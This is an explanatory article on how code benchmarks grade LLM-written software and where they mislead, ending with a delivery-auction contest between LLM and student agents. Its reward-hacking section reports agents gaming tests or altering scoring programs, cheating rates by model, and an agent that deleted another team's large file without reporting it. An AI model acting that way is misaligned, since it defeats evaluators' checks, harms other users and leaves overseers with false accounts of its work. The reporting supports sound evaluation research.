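# Passing Unit Tests and Winning Competitions: What Code Benchmarks Show About LLM Competence in Long-Horizon Software Engineering

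## What does passing a unit test show about a program?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer code. To evaluate that code, researchers give a model a fixed set of programming tasks, called a benchmark, and run the programs it writes. Most benchmarks grade these programs with unit tests, which are small automatic checks that each run the code on one input and compare the result with the correct output. A model's pass rate is the share of tasks on which its code passes every test. Pass rates have climbed steeply since 2021, and a high pass rate shows that a model's code usually runs and gives the correct output for the inputs tested. Most benchmarks don't test whether the same model could write a program that plans ahead or beats a rival program at a shared task.

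### One function and its tests

The function below adds 1 to every number in a list. It is slightly simplified from HumanEval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2021. The three `assert` lines are unit tests of the kind such benchmarks use.

```python
def incr_list(l):
    """Add 1 to every number in the list."""
    return [i + 1 for i in l]

assert incr_list([1, 2, 3]) == [2, 3, 4]
assert incr_list([5, 3, 5]) == [6, 4, 6]
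assert incr_list([]) == []
```

A model gets the function's name and description and has to supply the line that starts with `return`. Each `assert` line then runs the function on one list and stops with an error if the result differs from the list on the right. The method is meant to ignore style, so a ten-line loop that returned the same results would also pass. Researchers had often scored generated code by its textual resemblance to a reference solution, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced HumanEval, found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did.

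If the last line of the function is changed to `return l[1:] + [l[-1] + 1]`, the function drops the first number and appends the last number plus one. On [1, 2, 3] this gives [2, 3, 4], so the first test passes, although the function is wrong for every list that does not count upwards in ones. The second test fails. Passing a suite of tests shows that a program works on the inputs in the suite. For all other inputs, one has to trust that whoever wrote the tests chose well, and sometimes they did not. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reported that single-attempt pass rates on HumanEval fell by up to 19.3% when many more tests were added.

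HumanEval has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The researchers wrote the problems by hand, because their model had trained on code from GitHub, the site where programmers share their projects, and GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises. They also had to settle how many attempts a model should get. An LLM chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt produces different code each time. Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it for a problem, they generate n attempts, count the number c that pass, and compute

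pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all fail. With 200 attempts, the number Chen and colleagues used, and 20 passes among them, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. Codex, the OpenAI model in the paper, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

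The second figure needs care because the benchmark uses its tests to pick a successful attempt out of the hundred. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of the problems this way, but 44.5% when judged only on the attempt to which it had assigned the highest average probability. A user without tests also has to choose an attempt without knowing which ones pass.

Problems of this size no longer separate strong models. On SvelteBench, a leaderboard that applies pass@1 to short tasks in the Svelte web framework, 31 of 246 models have a perfect score. The software part of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has headings for SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and Vibe Code Bench but none for HumanEval.

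### Grading a patch to a real project

Programmers mostly change existing software and seldom write a single function from scratch. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) turned that work into a benchmark. It started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, came with tests and ran without errors. The average project has 438,000 lines of code and the average human fix changes 33 of them, so a good part of the difficulty is finding where to make the change.

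The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix. It produces a patch, which is a file listing the lines to change. The evaluation software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they check that the patch fixes the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the human fix, so they check that the patch has broken nothing else. The median task has 51 of these tests. The model sees neither group (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024), since a model that could read the tests could write code that fits them and little else. In one of OpenAI's examples, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test calls the function on that expression and compares the answer with the correct one.

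A single failure is enough for a patch to count as unsolved. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) puts partial fixes, fixes that break something else and missing patches all in that category. Some newer benchmarks are less strict. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) grades 100 tasks by weighted criteria with partial credit, and adds gates for faults that would make a project's maintainer refuse the change. In that test, from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Scores are still capped at 1.0, which the reference solution gets by construction, so a better patch would score no higher.

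When SWE-bench appeared, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the issues. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for fairness. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of this subset but 16% of the original set, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. The best score on Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0% and Claude Mythos 5 had scored 95.5%, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the model developers' own documents.

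Any such score depends partly on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes a run of SWE-bench Verified that used the same simple agent and prompt for every model. The best score was 76.8%.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, citing flawed tests and leaked answers, and recommended the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports that frontier models' scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page has no SWE-bench row and lists newer coding tests, including FrontierCode 2.0, at 49.1%, and FrontierSWE v2, at 69.9%.

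### Tasks without a correct answer

For every benchmark so far, somebody knew in advance what a correct result looks like. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis and Goel, November 2025) contrasts code that merely compiles with code that competes, by setting ordinary unit-test problems beside an assignment to write a program that runs a delivery company. The assignment ends with the instruction "Maximize your profit and win the competition!" Nobody can write down the right output for such a task, and nobody knows the highest possible profit, so we can't measure how far a program falls short of it. In the tournament that followed, students' programs took the top places against programs by GPT-5 and other 2025 models.

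Suppose that companies bid for a delivery job that would cost any of them 100. The lowest bid wins, and the winner receives what it bid. Program A always bids 110, and program B always bids 105. Against a rival that bids 108, A earns nothing and B earns 5. Against a rival that bids 120, A earns 10 and B still earns 5. Which program is better depends on the rival's bid, so a unit test that required a bid of 105 would fail A even though A earns more against the second rival.

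Unit tests can still check a program's validity, meaning whether it runs and obeys the rules. For example, they can check that it returns its bid before time runs out, never loads a van beyond its capacity, and collects each parcel before delivering it. They do not measure its strength, or how well it does against other programs. Two programs could pass every validity test anyone cared to write and still differ in strength. More tests do not help, because all the programs that pass a pass-or-fail suite get the same score, and in a competitive task the differences that matter are among those programs.

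A test can reasonably measure strength too, for example by requiring a program to beat a baseline agent, a deliberately simple reference opponent, in at least 60 games out of 100. A ladder, which is a ranked series of fixed opponents, amounts to a long row of such tests. But the information then comes from the opponent and the match, and somebody has to build both. Programs that pass also get the same result until someone adds a harder opponent.

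One delivery program can be stronger than another partly because it plans over a long horizon, considering how each decision will help or hinder later ones. A company that has agreed to carry a parcel from Geneva to Zurich can take a second parcel along the same road at almost no marginal cost, which is the extra cost of one more job given the jobs it already has. It may therefore be worth accepting the first parcel at a loss.

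Reasoning about opponents also matters, because a program can earn more by estimating what rivals will do and acting on the estimate. In the toy market, a program with a good opponent model (the component that makes this estimate) would bid 107 against the first rival and 119 against the second. It would earn 7 and 19 respectively, while A and B earned at most 5 and 10.

The remaining ability is optimising under a time limit. No known method finds the cheapest routes for several vans in a manageable time as the number of parcels grows. A program with only seconds to answer has to search for good routes instead, which is called heuristic optimisation. Unit tests can check any of these abilities on a small scale, for example by comparing a short route with the known optimum, but they rarely test how the abilities interact.

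### Writing a player, and rating it

Games can test a model by having it play, reading the state of the board and choosing each move, or by having it write a program that plays in its place. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) uses the second method. Models write and revise programs for six arenas, environments that run several programs against one another and score them. The arenas include poker and a tank battle called RoboCode.

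A model that plays a game itself can respond to a surprise when it happens, while a model that writes a program to play has to foresee the surprise and code the response beforehand. So a program's defeat does not show that the model that wrote it would play badly, and a model that plays well may still write poor players. Planning happens both in the program during a match and in the model when it edits its code, which CodeClash allows before each of 15 rounds. Programs can also be saved and reused, so Danassis and Goel could enter ones that students had written in 2020, before LLMs could help them.

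In CodeClash, an invalid program loses the round, so the win rate alone does not show whether a poor record came from a weak strategy or from code that failed to run.

To turn many wins and losses into a ranking, Yang and colleagues use the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player gets a number, and only the difference d between a player's number and the opponent's matters:

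expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The expected score is the chance of winning, with a draw worth half a win. Equally rated players have an expected score of 0.5, and a player with a 400-point lead has 10/11, or about 91%. In CodeClash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating, 1389, and GPT-5 mini had 1200. The 189-point lead gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−189/400)), or about 0.75, so it would be expected to win about three in four of their 15-round tournaments. Chess federations adjust ratings as results come in, but Yang and colleagues fitted all the ratings at once to the observed win rates, so the order of the matches had no effect.

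A single rating per player leaves out differences between games. In poker alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated 1248 and the other model 1429, which gives Claude only a 26% chance of winning. Elo ratings also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which can happen when strategies counter one another. The scale has no fixed zero, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave each prediction unchanged. Even a pool of weak programs has a top-rated member, so a high rating among models does not show how they would fare against programs written by people unless the pool includes some.

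## How much do test scores overstate ordinary software work?

Most programmers fix bugs and add features, and never write code that has to beat a rival program. A patch can pass every unit test and still be wrong, even in this ordinary work, where someone can usually check the result and tests should be most reliable. It can also repeat an answer from the model's training data, fail a maintainer's review, or exploit the tests without doing the job. Researchers have measured these four problems separately, mostly on SWE-bench and related benchmarks. Longer projects add another problem, because each change has to work with the code that earlier changes left behind.

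### Wrong code that passes

A test suite catches only the mistakes that its inputs trigger. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, an automatic way of generating more inputs, and used it to expand HumanEval. ChatGPT suggests some inputs for a function, a program alters them to make many more, and a correct solution supplies the expected outputs. The expanded benchmark had about 80 times as many tests, which lowered pass rates by as much as 28.9%, depending on how many attempts at each problem the researchers counted. The models are long obsolete, but the result is still a useful measure of how many errors a small test suite can miss, because only the tests changed.

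Incomplete tests miss people's mistakes too. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that contestants had submitted to the Universal Online Judge, a website that scores solutions to programming puzzles by running them on stored tests. Given plenty of computing time, the best language models found errors in over 5% of the submissions that had earned full marks, across about 30 problems. With a single attempt, even the strongest models missed the error in more than half of a set of submissions that the site's users had already shown to be wrong.

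For larger tasks, the evidence comes from OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark that the company had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. Five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the label they chose most often was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch could pass. AI agents doing the same review put that share at 4.1%.

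Tests taken from real projects also reject some correct work. For its February 2026 statement on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, the hidden tests for one task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy task came from a change that repaired three faults, and its tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

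Engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro broken, some because the tests were too strict and some because they were too lax, and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Because strict tests lower a score and lax tests raise it, an individual score could be too low or too high.

### Answers seen in training

Strict tests should have limited scores on SWE-bench Verified to 83.6%, the result of solving every task except the 82 flawed ones. But Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% by June 2026. That is 475 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible for anyone. Skilled guessing may explain some of these passes, since a function's name often follows the conventions of its project. Memory would also explain them. SWE-bench draws its tasks from public projects, and model developers train on public code,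 so the original fixes, including the function names the tests require, may have been in the training data.

OpenAI first noticed this in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. One came from Django, a web framework, and its tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and concluded that the hidden tests would check for it.

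The company then tested directly whether models had memorized the tasks. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the human fix, and 15 turns to get another model to produce those details without giving them away. A third model judged how much the tested model had revealed, and people checked the worst cases. Given a short piece of one task description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix, including the class, the method and the new condition. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by another fix and quoted a programmer's comment from that fix word for word. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash recited the task's description and fix. All the models tested could reproduce such details for some tasks.

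The probe shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but it is harder to say how much this raised their scores. OpenAI found that models do better on problems they have seen but did not say by how much, and a model may recite a fix that it could also have worked out. The mix of tasks suggests that exposure was widespread, since by Willison's count 231 of the 500 come from Django, one of the most discussed Python projects on the internet.

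Answers can also reach an agent during the test. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information the evaluators didn't intend it to have, and its examples include runs on SWE-bench Verified. NIST found such cases by searching records of past runs with an automated tool, which may have missed some, and having people confirm each one.

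Scale AI tried to prevent this problem when it built SWE-Bench Pro. According to Tessl, a software company, Scale AI spread the 1,865 tasks over public, held-out and commercial codebases so that no developer could have trained on all of them. OpenAI's probe found fewer leaks in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later stopped recommending the benchmark, mainly because of broken tasks rather than memorization.

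### Patches that maintainers would refuse

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, studied the gap between passing the tests and being useful to a project in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, without knowing who or what had written a patch, and either accepted it or asked for changes.

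Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, and the models' scores were again about half of their test scores.

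Some of the rejected patches had not solved the problem in the issue, and some had broken other code, so the tests had been too weak. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely changed, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

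The models were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR expects that better prompting or a round of feedback would fix many of the problems. But the researchers also made the test easier by deleting leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The sample was small, covering only three of the benchmark's twelve projects and nothing from Django.

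It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only the best models of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. ExpertCrowd-SWE, which rejects solutions with faults that a maintainer would refuse, has tested newer models, but on different tasks, so its scores can't be used to measure how far models have improved since then.

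METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's reviewers, by contrast, found flaws in more than half of the tasks they examined, but the two groups answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests were fair, on tasks chosen because a strong model kept failing them. METR's maintainers judged whether they would accept a particular patch, and a patch that fails an unfair test may have other things wrong with it.

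### Agents that game the tests

The simplest way to cheat on the list function from HumanEval is to write a program that recognizes the three lists in the tests and returns the stored answer for each, without adding 1 to any number. Researchers call it reward hacking when work satisfies a task's checks but violates its purpose. SWE-bench's hidden tests rule out this crude version, but a coding agent can run commands and edit files, so it has other ways to cheat, such as altering the program that does the scoring.

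How often agents cheat varies widely between models. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported the highest rates, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and the four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%.

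Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order among the best models means little. The difference between 4% and 60% is far larger than that uncertainty. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Subtracting these rates from a model's coding scores would be wrong, because the scenarios cover many kinds of ordinary jobs and some of the cheating has nothing to do with unit tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. The tracker measures a tendency to cheat, and how much that tendency inflates a benchmark score depends on what the benchmark lets an agent see and change.

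The set-up can greatly affect how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents in all. When he told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. A team of agents sharing one project may therefore produce far more worthless passes than the same model would alone.

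### Changing the same code again and again

The results so far concern single patches. Software projects last for years, and most of the work on them is changing existing code. A benchmark can lengthen the task by requiring one much larger change or many changes in a row.

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on larger changes, taken from the release histories of seven Python projects. The agent gets one version of a project and the release notes for the next, usually with the text of the linked issues and pull requests, and has to produce the new version without internet access. Across the 48 tasks, the human solution changes an average of 611 lines in 21 files, compared with 33 lines for an average SWE-bench fix. The average task has 874 tests, and all the relevant ones must pass.

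GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 22.9% of SWE-EVO. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, solved 25% of SWE-EVO. Le and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that agents struggle with sustained work across many files. They may be right, but the grading rule alone could produce much of the drop, because a release counts as solved only if everything in it is solved. A model with an independent 72.8% chance of solving each issue would solve all the issues in a release of four 28% of the time, and in a release of five 20% of the time. Many SWE-EVO releases bundle more issues than that. The tasks that no model solved, about 64% of the total, had 14.8 linked pull requests on average, compared with 1.7 for the easiest tasks.

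A softer measure in the same paper gives credit for partial work. The fix rate of a task is

fix rate = (failing tests that the patch repairs) / (failing tests that it should repair)

and it drops to zero if the patch breaks any test that used to pass. GPT-4.1 and the open model gpt-oss-120b each solved 2.1% of the tasks with one scaffold, but their fix rates were 4.7% and 2.1%. Both are very low, so most patches either repaired little or broke something.

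The choice of scaffold made a large difference for some models. Le and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result, but their results table lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 at 39.6% with the SWE-agent scaffold and 4.2% with OpenHands. The benchmark has only 48 tasks, so each is worth about two points, and the 95% confidence interval around a score of 25% runs from 15% to 39%. It can show that releases are much harder than single issues, but it can't rank models with similar scores.

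Le and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini read the failed attempts and label the main cause of each. More than 60% of GPT-5's failures came from misreading the release notes. Smaller models more often wrote wrong code, misused their tools or made syntax errors. Nobody has yet checked the labels against human judgement.

In SWE-EVO the agent submits its work once, whereas in *SWE-CI* (2026) agents can revise the code over repeated rounds of testing. "CI" stands for continuous integration, the practice of testing a project automatically after every change. According to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), each task starts with an old version of a project and the tests of a later version. One agent, the architect, studies the failing tests and writes requirements, and a second agent, the programmer, changes the code to meet them. The tests run again, and the cycle repeats until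 they all pass or the agents reach the limit on rounds. The published release has 226 tasks. *SWE-CI* tested 20 models from eight companies and found that agents had particular trouble with regressions, changes that break something that used to work.

Agents in SWE-CI still start from a design that people made, and they work towards tests that they can see failing. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) object in *SlopCodeBench* that such an agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own early decisions. In their benchmark, the agent starts from an empty folder. Each of the 36 problems has between three and eight stages, 196 in total, and at every stage the agent gets a new specification and its code from the previous stage. It has no memory of the earlier conversation and never sees the tests. The specification defines only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent chooses the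 internal design.

In one problem, the agent has to write a program that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. If the agent writes Python's rules into every part of the program at the start, it has to rewrite much of the program at the second stage and again at the last. Keeping the rules for each language in one place avoids most of this rewriting.

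Orlanski and colleagues scored each stage in three ways. The strictest requires every test to pass, including all the tests from earlier stages. The next ignores the earlier tests, and the mildest counts only the core tests, which check behaviour that the specification states or shows. These are the best runs of some of the 15 models:

| Model | All tests | New tests only | Core tests only | Erosion |
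|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 |

No model passed every test at every stage of any problem. This strict score understates performance, because a mistake at the second stage can count against all the later ones. The benchmark also excludes problems that frontier agents could solve in one go, so the low scores are partly due to problem selection. But even when only the new tests counted, the best model failed nearly three-quarters of the stages.

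The last column describes the state of the code. Orlanski and colleagues give every function a mass, equal to its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate paths through a function, and it rises with every "if" and every loop. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, if a program has two functions, each with a complexity of 9 and a length of 25 lines, each has a mass of 9 × 5 = 45, and erosion is zero. If an agent adds a feature to one of them, raising its complexity to 12 and its length to 36 lines, that function's mass becomes 72 and erosion rises to 72/117, or 0.62. Because a small edit can change erosion this much when it pushes a function over the threshold, a single reading is less informative than a trend over many programs.

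Erosion rose over the stages of a problem in 77% of runs, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code, rose in 75.5%. CodeClash's codebases grew cluttered in a similar way. As erosion and verbosity rose, the share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the average cost of a stage more than doubled. The untidy code may have caused the failures, but later stages may also be harder. A proper test would give agents a clean codebase at a late stage and see how much better they do.

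Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects and found the agents' code twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. The human projects also got worse over their recorded histories, but less often and by smaller amounts. The agents' programs were small and new, while the human projects were established. This may account for some of the gap in erosion, because a program with few functions can more easily have most of its complexity in one of them. The difference in size is less of a problem for comparing how fast the code decayed. Prompts for clean code lowered initial verbosity by up to about a third, but the code then deteriorated at the same pace. These prompts also raised the average cost of each stage by 12.1% and lowered correctness by 2.3 points.

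OpenAI now has newer models than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and benchmark scores go out of date quickly, as those on SWE-Bench Pro did. The SWE-EVO and SlopCodeBench scores are therefore most useful for comparing kinds of work within one generation of models. Those models scored several times higher on single issues than on releases or on repeated changes to their own code.

### More code and more software

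Benchmarks are only a proxy for how these tools affect companies' work, which researchers have begun to measure directly. In early 2025 METR found that AI tools slowed open-source developers down, even though the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR now thinks the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that newer AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. At the upper end, programmers did a little over twice as much coding per release (2.8 ÷ 1.3). Downloads did not rise to match.

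*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The study followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer did double, and the share later reverted did not rise. If the extra code had been full of obvious faults, that share would have risen.

Both findings can be true because they concern different stages of development. A pull request counts as soon as somebody submits it. A release also needs review, testing and a decision that the product is ready, and AI may have sped up those steps much less. The extra work may also have gone into larger releases rather than more of them.

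The share of reverted changes is a good check for broken code, but it misses most unnecessary code. Programmers undo a change that crashes the system, but they seldom undo one that works and is twice as long as it needs to be, which is the kind of change SlopCodeBench's verbosity measure detects. The company had also made the number of pull requests a target, which developers can reach partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The result from He and colleagues is therefore good evidence against a large increase in broken code, but weaker evidence that the company got twice as much software.

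### What better tests can repair

Many of these problems come from bad tests, and people can write better ones. OpenAI adds that flaws are now easier to find because AI agents can read tests, patches and failed attempts on a scale that human reviewers could not manage. EvalPlus showed in 2023 that a program can strengthen weak tests by generating the missing ones, and Xu and colleagues' models found errors that a working judging system had missed. SlopCodeBench avoids overly strict tests by checking only a program's input and output, so an agent can name its functions as it likes.

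Adding tests doesn't help when the answers are in the training data, because a model that remembers the original fix will pass the new tests too. Avoiding this problem requires new, unpublished tasks. OpenAI has asked for more privately written benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. However, outsiders cannot check private tasks for flaws, and OpenAI's audits of two public benchmarks found many. Tasks also become harder to keep private the more often developers run their models on them.

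Better tests would catch some of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected, namely those that did not solve the problem or that broke other code. Poor quality is harder to test for, but SWE-CI makes one aspect of it measurable by defining maintainable code as code that still works after later changes. This test takes many rounds of work and misses problems a reviewer would notice right away, such as a patch that ignores the project's conventions. To catch those, a benchmark needs human reviewers or detailed marking criteria like those of ExpertCrowd-SWE.

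Hidden tests help against stored answers, but adding more tests doesn't stop an agent that can alter the scoring program. Evaluators have to prevent the agent from accessing that program and monitor what the agent does. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes monitoring easier by planting loopholes in a set of command-line tasks, so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. Detection may not be enough when agents share their work. In one of Vaid's experiments, 34% of the agents cheated even though an AI reviewer had already rejected a cheat.

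## How did LLM-written agents fare against student-written ones in a delivery market?

A contest between programs avoids some of the weaknesses of unit tests, since a memorized answer is not guaranteed to win. Danassis and Goel ran one in 2025 based on an assignment from a graduate course at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. They entered 40 programs written by LLMs, 12 written by students and 5 baseline agents. Students' programs took the top five places, and 33 of the 40 LLM programs ranked below a baseline that bids the same amount for every delivery job. The LLMs were GPT-5 and others available in 2025, which their developers have since replaced.

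### Two companies and fifty tasks

In the assignment, called the Auction, Pickup and Delivery Problem, two delivery companies compete for tasks. Each company has two vehicles, which differ in capacity, cost per kilometre and starting city. An auction house offers 50 tasks one after another, each a parcel with a weight, a pickup city and a destination. For each task, both companies submit a secret bid stating how much they want to be paid for the delivery. Under the rules of this reverse first-price auction, the lower bidder wins the task and is paid the amount it bid.

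A company has to deliver every parcel it wins. Its profit is

profit = (sum of its winning bids) − (kilometres driven × cost per kilometre, added up over its vehicles)

and the company with the higher profit wins the match.

A program has a fixed amount of time to bid and plan its routes. It has to price each parcel with no information about which tasks will come later or how many. Even the cost of delivering the parcels it already holds is hard to work out. If each pickup has to come before its delivery, a van with n parcels can order its stops in (2n)!/2ⁿ ways, which is 6 for two parcels and about 2.4 quadrillion for ten. A program that overestimates its costs because its route planner is poor will bid too high and lose tasks it could have carried out cheaply.

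### A bidding example

Suppose that cities A, B, C and D lie in that order along a straight road, each 10 km from the next. Two companies, Red and Blue, each have one van at A. Each van costs 1 per kilometre to run and can carry both parcels at once. The auction house first offers task 1, a parcel from A to C, and then task 2, a parcel from B to D.

Task 1 costs either company 20, the price of driving from A to C. If Red wins it, Red's van will pass through B on the way to C and can collect the second parcel there. The only extra driving is the 10 km from C to D, so Red's marginal cost for Task 2 is 10. Blue's van is still empty, so Task 2 would cost Blue 30, for driving 10 km to B and another 20 km to D.

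Assume that Blue always bids its marginal cost, which means 20 and then 30. Red can bid in the same way, or it can look ahead:

| | Red bids its marginal cost | Red looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bid for Task 1 | 20 | 15 |
| Bid for Task 2 | 10 | 29 |
| Income | 30 | 44 |
| Driving cost | 30 | 30 |
| Profit | 0 | 14 |

In the first column, the bids for Task 1 tie at 20, but Red earns nothing whichever company gets the parcel. A task's marginal cost is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes it minus the cost of the cheapest plan without it. The marginal costs of all the tasks a company has won add up to the cost of its final plan, because the costs of the intermediate plans cancel. A company that bids its exact marginal costs therefore makes zero profit, whatever set of tasks it wins.

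In the second column, Red bids 5 below cost for Task 1 to make sure it wins the parcel that takes its van towards C. It then bids 29 for Task 2, just under Blue's 30, although the extra driving costs only 10. Red loses 5 on Task 1 and gains 19 on Task 2.

To bid like this, Red has to estimate Blue's cost for Task 2, which it can do by tracking the tasks Blue has won. Red also has to gamble that a task like Task 2 will come up, because it would lose 5 if the auction ended after Task 1. If Task 2 comes up with probability p, and Red otherwise wins nothing more, its expected profit is 19p − 5, which is positive when p is above about 26%. Blue may make the same calculation. If both companies knew that Task 2 was coming, they could undercut each other on Task 1 until the winning bid fell to about 1, and the winner would earn nothing overall.

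Both versions of Red's program would pass the same validity tests.

### The entrants

Members of EPFL's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote the five baseline agents before LLMs could help them. The simplest, Naive, charges for the drive from its current city to the pickup point and on to the destination, and adds a little randomness. It uses only one vehicle and delivers parcels one at a time. Honest finds the vehicle that could take the parcel most cheaply and bids roughly the marginal cost. ExpCostFixedBid generates ten random tasks, estimates their average marginal cost, and bids that average for every real task.

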